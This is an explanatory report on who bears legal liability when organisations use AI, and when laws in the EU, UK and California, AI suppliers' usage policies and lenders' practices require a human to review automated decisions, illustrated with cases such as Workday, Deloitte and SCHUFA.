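An organisation that reviews AI outputs carefully can still be liable for harm, because some duties are "non-delegable", meaning that it remains responsible for them even if it gives the work to someone else. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's examples, cited in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), are a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. An organisation with such a duty would probably be liable for harm done by AI even if it had not been careless in allowing staff to use it. Clyde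 & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies this to National Health Service trusts. For clinicians themselves, the firm expects courts to keep using the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did.

Human review can increase a company's exposure to defamation claims. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce suggested that a company is more likely to count as the publisher of a false statement if it manually reviews the AI's output before publication. Skipping the review doesn't necessarily protect the company, because deliberately using AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business also makes it more likely to count as a publisher.

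The statement does not bind any court, although Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

### Workday and the customer's recruiter

Air Canada was using its own chatbot. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant sells software that other companies use to handle job applications, and those companies' employees make the final decision. Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He claims that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

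In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

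Workday then argued that it did not recommend anyone, apparently because its software could not reject an applicant without the employer's participation. Judge Lin addressed this argument in a May 2025 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). She wrote that Mobley's theory was that the software took part in the decision, and that a system can do so without rejecting anyone automatically. One of Workday's tools grades how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant graded "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation even though a recruiter made the final choice. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates by its own criteria. If Workday's software did no more than that, Workday would not be liable as an agent.

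Lin's order allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, but they now face a harder test. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that each employer chooses which features to switch on, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. It also pointed out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

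Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that if Lin breaks up the age group, Workday wants the claims of the group's members dismissed in a way that leaves them free to sue individually.

An employer may keep a recruiter in the final decision to reduce its own legal risk, but Workday points to those recruiters in its defence, arguing that the employers made the decisions. If that argument succeeds, the employers become the more obvious defendants. A recruiter's involvement also makes it harder for a rejected applicant to prove that the software caused the rejection, because the recruiter may have had other reasons. Lin answered in 2025 that the court could examine the software's effect on older applicants as a group, however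 much weight each employer gave to the software's scores.

### When a professional has signed

An expert report that Deloitte sold to the Australian government under its own name contained AI-generated errors. The government hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media to problems after the government published the report. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

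The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the correspondence in *Documents released under FOI*. On August 22, 2025, the department forwarded a journalist's questions about the report to Deloitte. The report's errors included attributing two non-existent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department that had agreed to the AI tools, complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed references without mentioning AI.

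Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because the payment was meant for a report that met professional standards, and because Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte corrected the report after a review directed by its chief risk officer, and maintained that the changes did not affect its findings. It then refunded the money, a little over a fifth of the contract's value. The dispute never reached a court, so it set no legal precedent. The department's complaint about quality would have been the same if a junior consultant had invented the references.

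Lawyers face a stricter version of the same rule because they personally vouch for any court filing they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the filing without checking whether the cases it cited were real. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

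Fines have not stopped people from filing AI-invented material in court. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held more than 700 decisions by December 2025, and Charlotin was adding several a day. Many involve people who represented themselves rather than lawyers, and the database does not show how many lawyers caught an invented case before filing. Even so, hundreds of decisions show that the threat of personal punishment does not reliably make people check what they file, though the judge still knows whom to punish.

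### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argued that blame is often misplaced because it tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver in a crash. In Elish's version, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of an indicator light that showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mistakenly stalled the plane. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but Elish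 pointed out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

Someone who approves AI outputs all day can be in a similar position. The software handles the routine cases and employees gradually lose the habit of working them out themselves, but the company still expects them to spot the rare case that is wrong.

Elish chose her cases as warnings, so they don't show how often blame falls unfairly. Operators are also sometimes at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while, according to the police, the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticised the driver's inattention and the company's poor safety culture. In civil cases, an employer usually has to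 pay for an employee's carelessness at work, so a reviewer doesn't protect the company from damages in the way Elish's metaphor might suggest. The reviewer is more likely to face the other consequences, such as dismissal, a lost licence or a criminal charge.

There is also a strong argument for naming one person who will answer for the system. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes what happens otherwise. When many people contribute to a computer system, each can blame another, or the computer, and the injured person may never find out who was responsible. Nobody has a strong reason to fix the system either. If everyone knows in advance that a particular executive will have to answer for the system, that executive has a reason to ask for tests and to stop the system when the results are bad.

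Elish's and Nissenbaum's arguments are compatible if the person named as responsible has real power over the system. At Deloitte, the chief risk officer directed the review that corrected the report. A risk officer can change how a whole firm uses AI, but a claims handler with three minutes for each case can't. A company can fairly hold the handler responsible for errors that someone with the same time and information should have noticed, but not for the software's overall error rate.

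### How jurors judge a person who overrules the AI

If a reviewer's employer can be sued over a decision, the reviewer has to consider how that decision will look afterwards. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, others that an AI system had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

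| Share of participants siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI was right and the radiologist disagreed with it, support for the patient rose by about 14 to 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, its agreement gave the radiologist little or no protection. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms tended to reduce the penalty. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep records of their systems' errors as well as their doctors' decisions.

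In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to provide standard care more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage.

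Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, so actual verdicts may differ. But if doctors expect to be judged this way, they have a motive to accept an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. Doctors who do so are no longer an independent check on the software, and some patients will have unnecessary scans or biopsies. Refusing to use AI may also be legally risky. The UK taskforce concluded that professionals could be negligent for not using it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

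### Insurance

Companies normally insure themselves against such claims, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, including claims that a company failed to detect AI-generated content or had inadequate policies or training on AI.

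Under wording that broad, employing a reviewer would not restore the cover, because a claim that an employee approved a faulty AI output still arises from the use of AI. A firm could do everything its risk team asked and still have to pay the damages itself if it lost a lawsuit. It is unclear how many companies have accepted such exclusions, and insurers can offer them without imposing them on every customer.

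Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer needs to know how accurate the tool was at the start. A company's test records from human review could help establish this, even if a person no longer approves each case when the loss occurs.

### Reputation

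The main experimental evidence suggests that the public forgives a machine's mistake more readily than a person's, although executives who worry about reputation tend to assume the opposite. In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi ran eight experiments in which people learned that a brand had caused harm through an error. Participants responded less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. They saw the algorithm as less capable of acting on its own intentions, and so less responsible for the harm.

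In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm treated people unfairly than when a manager did, because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. Participants were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable. Judges may not share that view, as Workday has found, so a company could draw relatively little public anger and still face a serious lawsuit.

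The advantage for algorithms has limits. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people judged the brand more harshly when the algorithm seemed humanlike, used machine learning, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. A modern customer service chatbot usually meets at least three of these conditions. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who use such systems every day may now expect more of them.

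They also found that after an algorithm's error, people responded less negatively to the brand if they learned that technology, rather than people, was supervising the algorithm. This matters for a company that relies on human review to protect its image. A likely explanation is that a human supervisor gives the public someone to hold responsible. The 2026 experiments on AI-human teams, in which observers shifted blame to the person, fit this explanation.

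An AI system's error can also damage trust in other systems. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung compared people who learned of a government algorithm's failure with people who learned of an official's failure. The first group was more likely to expect other algorithms to fail than the second was to expect other officials to fail. A run of chatbot mistakes at other banks might therefore hurt a bank more than a mistake by its own chatbot.

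Business buyers may have different standards from consumers. In *Why AI-related conduct risk is reshaping the business agenda*, Alexandra Mihailescu Cichon reports a 2026 survey of more than 500 senior executives at banks and investment firms. For important investment and risk decisions, 35% trusted data produced by AI alone and 67% trusted data that combined AI with human analysis. Mihailescu Cichon works for RepRisk, which co-ran the survey, paid for the article, and sells risk data for such decisions. The survey also asked executives what they trusted before anything had gone wrong, while the experiments measured people's reactions afterwards. Human review could plausibly help a company win customers and still make the public angrier when the review fails.

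## Where do laws and suppliers' terms require a human?

Few laws require a person to make each decision. The rules differ a lot in what they require, though companies often talk about a single legal requirement for a "human in the loop".

| What the law requires | Example | Does a person decide every case? |
|---|---|---|
| A person must make or confirm the decision | California's 2026 law on firing and disciplining workers | Yes, if the employer relies mainly on software |
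| A person must be able to oversee the system | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | No, with one exception |
| The affected person can ask for human review | Britain's data protection law since February 2026 | Only on request |
| The company must give reasons | US rules on refusing credit | No |

A company that confuses these rules may pay for approvals that no law requires, or assume that letting people appeal is enough when a person had to make the decision in the first place. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is especially easy to misread because it combines several of these rules.

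### The EU's ban and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects. A company can still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

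The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these automated decisions. An Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. This duty requires the company to understand the decision well enough to explain it, but doesn't require a person to take part in making it.

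Whether the ban applies often depends on the word "solely". The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the EU considered a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covered refusals of credit. The difficult question was whether a score could itself be a decision.

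The court held that the score could itself count as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. If only the lender's refusal had counted, the rules would not have applied to SCHUFA, and the lender might not have been able to explain a score it had not calculated. The court sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

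Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that a bank's employees don't make a difference if they follow the score almost every time. This is reasonable, but the judges relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and did not examine what any loan officer had done. They also set no threshold. A lender whose staff depart from the score in 2% of cases probably still draws strongly on it, but this is much less clear at 30%.

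In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital laws. The proposal would have let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states apparently had doubts too, since their first compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They were still negotiating in May 2026, when the Council of the EU's presidency circulated its *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 22 keeps its original wording until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a change.

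### Britain's right of challenge

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already loosened Britain's version of the rule by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles apply from February 5, 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

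A British company can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health records. The company can automate these only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

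The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft that the regulator published in March, explains what would count as meaningful. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
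- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every case, before the decision takes effect, and wants the company to record what the reviewer did. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is a human resources manager who reviews attendance data before deciding to issue a warning to an employee whom an automated clocking-in system flagged for lateness. The ICO does not consider involvement meaningful when a bank's software raises customers' credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains.

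Spot checks are not enough either. When a company moves from approving every output to checking a sample, the decisions nobody checks become solely automated, however good the test results are. So do decisions that skip review because the system gave them a high confidence score. The company can still make the change, but it needs the safeguards ready on the day it stops approving each case.

The ICO's reading may change. Its consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026), and its guidance on automated decisions was still forthcoming in November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect before 2027. More clarity would help companies, which were applying the idea of meaningful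 involvement inconsistently, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026).

### California and Colorado

California's rule on dismissals comes closer to requiring a human decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

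The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, the state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The earlier version would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 therefore doesn't protect a job applicant in Derek Mobley's position, or a contract driver whose account a ride-hailing platform closes. On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed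 a bill that stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

The new law does not define "primarily relies". An employer could say that its software was only one of several factors, and then it would not owe the worker corroboration or a notice. The worker might find it hard to prove otherwise without the notice, which would have revealed the software's role.

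When he vetoed the first bill, Newsom also pointed to forthcoming regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency. These cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making for significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A business can stay outside the regulations if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Covered businesses must generally let consumers opt out, but in many cases they can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

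Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, let companies use AI to make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or insurance, but gave people the right to appeal an unfavourable decision. A person had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible. Lawmakers then postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, so that they could reconsider it. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect what Colorado now requires.

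### One dismissal, two reviews

The same decision can fall into different legal categories depending on how a human reviews it. Suppose a warehouse company's attendance software reports that a packer has missed 14 shifts in three months and recommends dismissing her.

If an AI system recommends firing a packer, a manager doing a nominal review sees her name, a red warning and a button marked "approve". The manager reviews 60 cases an hour, can't open personnel files and has never rejected a recommendation, so the packer loses her job. In a real review, the manager has 15 minutes, opens her file, finds that 11 of her 14 absences were protected medical leave and keeps her on. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* uses a similar case to explain what SB 947 requires.

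| | Nominal review | Real review |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Probably solely automated, so unlawful unless an exception applies | Outside the ban |
| UK, under the ICO's draft guidance | Solely automated, so the safeguards apply, with stricter limits if the software uses health data | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
| California, from July 2027 | Probably unlawful, because the manager corroborated nothing | The employer may not use the output to dismiss her |

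The company has a financial reason to prefer a nominal review and call it a real one. If the software makes 600 recommendations a month, approving them at one a minute takes 10 hours, while examining each for 15 minutes takes 150 hours. If no one looks closely at how the review is done, either kind takes the decision outside Article 22. The reviewer's job is then to change the decision's legal category, and the company has no legal reason to care whether they find errors.

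This incentive is strongest where automation is banned or hard to justify. In the EU, the warehouse company could rarely rely on consent, since a worker who depends on an employer for wages can't easily refuse. In Britain, it could now automate the dismissals openly and review only those that workers challenge. If 5% of the 600 workers challenged their dismissals and each review took half an hour, the total would be 15 hours, only five more than the nominal approvals. The British reform therefore makes a token reviewer less useful to companies, but it also removes a protection from workers who don't know how to challenge a decision or are afraid to.

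The limits on health data would make it hard for the company to automate this decision lawfully if the software reads the reasons for the packer's absences, because those reasons include her medical information. Removing them may avoid the restriction, but then the software can't distinguish medical leave from skipping work. A manager with access to the file can supply the missing information.

Regulators and courts sometimes look at what reviewers actually do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had been involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

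A much larger penalty against Uber is weaker evidence on this point, because the Dutch data protection authority did not have to decide how much human intervention would have been enough. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

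A fine of that size could lead companies to review decisions properly, or just to put a person's name in every log. Reviewers' time per case, access to the underlying records and authority to say no would help a regulator tell the difference better than the override rate.

### Oversight without approval

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

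None of this generally requires a person to approve each output. An employee who monitors a system and can halt it may be enough, depending on the risks and the setting. The exception is identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

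The high-risk list includes systems for hiring and dismissing workers, assessing students, deciding on public benefits, scoring people's credit, and pricing life and health insurance. It also covers some uses in policing, migration, the courts and critical infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, can also be high-risk.

Adding a reviewer affects a system's category less under the Act than under Article 22. The warehouse software is meant for dismissal decisions, so it is on the list whether or not a manager approves each one. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and software that judges workers by their attendance records probably does that.

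These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Council and the Parliament each backed a delay in March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The two reached a provisional agreement on May 7, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and the amendment entered into force on July 27. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 22 still applies to many of the same decisions, so the delay does not permit employers to automate dismissals.

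British regulators also ask for oversight rather than case-by-case approval when companies use AI agents to deal with customers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance on March 9, 2026 (Black, 2026, *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*). A business is as responsible for an agent's conduct as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent (Mondaq, *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*). This matches the Canadian tribunal's decision on Air Canada's chatbot. Companies that breach consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their global turnover.

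The CMA's guidance expects companies to test their agents, monitor them with regular human oversight and fix problems quickly. For an agent that handles refunds, this means including customers' legal rights in its instructions and having people regularly review its exchanges with customers. A retailer could let the agent refuse a refund without anyone's approval, provided the retailer's staff checked often enough to notice wrongful refusals. The CMA wants these checks so that companies find out whether their agents are breaking the law, but the ICO does not consider such spot checks enough to make a decision "human".

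In October the regulators turned to agents that act for consumers. On October 8 the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations manage agents' data protection risks. It described human approval for high-risk actions and limits on what an agent can access as emerging controls, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The CMA, the ICO and two other regulators followed on October 30 with the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They ask businesses to consider, among other questions, how a consumer gives an agent permission to act and who is responsible if something goes wrong, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on November 24, the CMA (2026) repeated that existing consumer law applied.

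### What AI suppliers' terms add

A company that builds on another firm's AI model also has to follow that firm's usage policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published policies that restrict high-stakes uses that don't involve a human.

| Supplier and version | Requirement | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automating high-stakes decisions without human review | Sensitive areas, including employment, credit, insurance, housing, education, law and medicine |
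| Anthropic, September 2025 | A qualified professional must review advice or decisions before they are final, and the company must disclose its use of AI | Consumer-facing uses in areas such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision | High-risk areas, such as employment, health care, finance, law, housing and insurance |

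Suppliers sometimes revise these policies, so a company needs to check the version its contract refers to. Large customers may also negotiate different terms.

Anthropic's requirement of a qualified professional is the strictest of the three, but it does not apply when one business uses the model to serve another. Google's "supervision" could include someone who monitors the system and steps in when necessary. OpenAI's "human review" suggests that a person looks at each decision, though the policy sets no standard for how thoroughly. If the warehouse company had built its software on an OpenAI model, the manager who approves 60 dismissals an hour might satisfy the policy's literal wording but fail the ICO's test.

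Suppliers' terms can be stricter than the law. British law may let an insurer refuse a claim automatically if it offers the customer a human review afterwards, but the insurer's AI supplier may require the review to come first. The terms don't apply to software built without the supplier's model, such as an older statistical model that scores claims. Two insurers could therefore make the same decision on identical claims, and only the one using the supplier's model would need a person to approve it.

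The terms are also harder to enforce than a law. A supplier can suspend a customer that breaks them, but it mostly sees its model's inputs and outputs, which do not show whether an employee read the output before acting on it. The packer could not normally sue under a contract between her employer and OpenAI. If she sues over her dismissal, the supplier can still use the clause to argue that her employer had promised to have someone review the decision.

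## How do lenders divide the decision between software and staff?

Lenders have long let software make final decisions on consumer loans. A bank can refuse someone a car loan without any employee reading the application, while a committee of senior bankers may debate a single loan to a company. Consumer lending shows that companies don't always keep a person in the final decision, even when errors can do serious harm. A wrong refusal can hurt the applicant, but the lender handles thousands of similar applications, so it can measure how well its software predicts repayment. This is harder to measure for corporate loans, because the lender makes far fewer of them and they differ much more from one another.

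Lenders adopted automated scoring because it was profitable. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, estimated that it raised profits at a large car finance company by about $1,000 a loan. Screening out risky borrowers and offering more generous loans to safer ones contributed about equally to the increase.

### How much do lenders automate?

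Lenders rarely publish the share of decisions they automate, which makes loan products hard to compare. American car loans are an exception because lenders that sell securities backed by them must report on each loan to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports show whether software or a person underwrote the loan, meaning assessed the risk and set the terms. Khoei (2025) used these reports to compare lenders in *When Models Fail*.

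| Who underwrites the loans | Lenders |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely software | Capital One, CarMax, Ford Credit, Exeter Finance, Hyundai Capital, Mercedes-Benz Financial, World Omni |
| Software and staff | Ally, American Honda Finance, BMW, GM Financial, Nissan, Santander, Toyota, Volkswagen |
| Staff only | Fifth Third Bank |

Nissan's staff underwrite more than half of its loans, while GM Financial relies much more on software, although both mainly finance new cars for similar customers. Each lender's share of staff-underwritten loans barely changed between 2018 and 2022, even though the technology improved and the pandemic disrupted lending, which suggests that the differences come from lasting choices by each company. Khoei thinks lenders with close ties to car dealers may keep underwriters because dealers pass on information that is hard to put into a model. The reports cover only loans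 that lenders made, so they don't show how many refusals were automatic.

Mortgage lenders use systems that, unlike car lenders' software, can't turn an applicant down on their own. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages, each provide a system that checks applications against their guidelines. If the system returns "Accept", the loan is eligible for purchase. If it returns "Caution", an underwriter has to examine the application. The system for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration similarly returns "Accept" or "Refer".

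### A consumer application

Suppose a nurse wants to borrow $25,000 to buy a car. The dealer sends her application to several lenders, as happens with about 90% of American car loans. Each lender gets her credit report from a credit bureau, calculates its own risk score and assigns her to a price tier.

The lender's software then applies two kinds of test. Policy rules set fixed limits, such as the largest loan the lender will make relative to the car's value. The score estimates how likely the nurse is to repay. An applicant with a good score can still fail a policy rule. For example, the nurse could have an excellent credit history but ask for too large a loan. The lender's managers choose both the rules and the score cut-offs.

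The software approves the loan if the applicant's finances and the deal look sound, and rejects it if she has heavy debts and a very low credit score. It sends the application to an underwriter if the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or if the data are incomplete or inconsistent, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match her address.

According to Khoei, the underwriter assesses the application separately, without seeing everything that led to the software's recommendation. That makes the underwriter a more independent check than someone who only confirms the software's answer. The underwriter can call the dealer, ask for documents, or approve the loan on condition that the nurse pays a larger deposit, finds a co-signer or chooses a cheaper car.

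More data could reduce the number of cases that need an underwriter. Some applicants have a "thin file", meaning too little credit history for a reliable conventional score, even if they always pay their rent on time. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) explains how a model can use a year of bank transactions to assess them. The model calculates figures such as average income, how much income varies, and how often the account is overdrawn, then compares the applicant with past borrowers. A loan officer could find the same information in bank statements, but it would take much longer.

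### Overrides in each direction

An underwriter can override a score in either direction. Lenders usually control the two kinds of override differently.

| | Low-side override | High-side override |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approves an applicant whose score is too low | Refuses an applicant whose score is high enough |
| Possible reason | An old bankruptcy, followed by years of steady income | A stated income that is implausible for the applicant's job |
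| Typical control | Approval by someone more senior, sometimes with a cap on the number | A specific written reason |
| What the lender learns later | Whether the borrower repaid | Nothing about whether the applicant would have repaid |

A useful record of an override includes the score, the software's recommendation, the final decision, the reason for the change and the name of whoever authorised it. The lender can then check whether some reasons lead to good loans and others to defaults, but this takes a lot of cases. If 14 of 200 low-side overrides (loans approved despite a score below the cutoff) default, the observed rate is 7%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 11%. A lender whose ordinary loans default at 5% couldn't tell from these cases whether its underwriters were choosing well.

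Firms also differ in how much freedom they give staff. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied suppliers that use a model to decide how much their business customers can buy on credit. Some firms required employees to follow the model's recommendation exactly. Others allowed limited changes without permission, or larger ones if senior managers approved.

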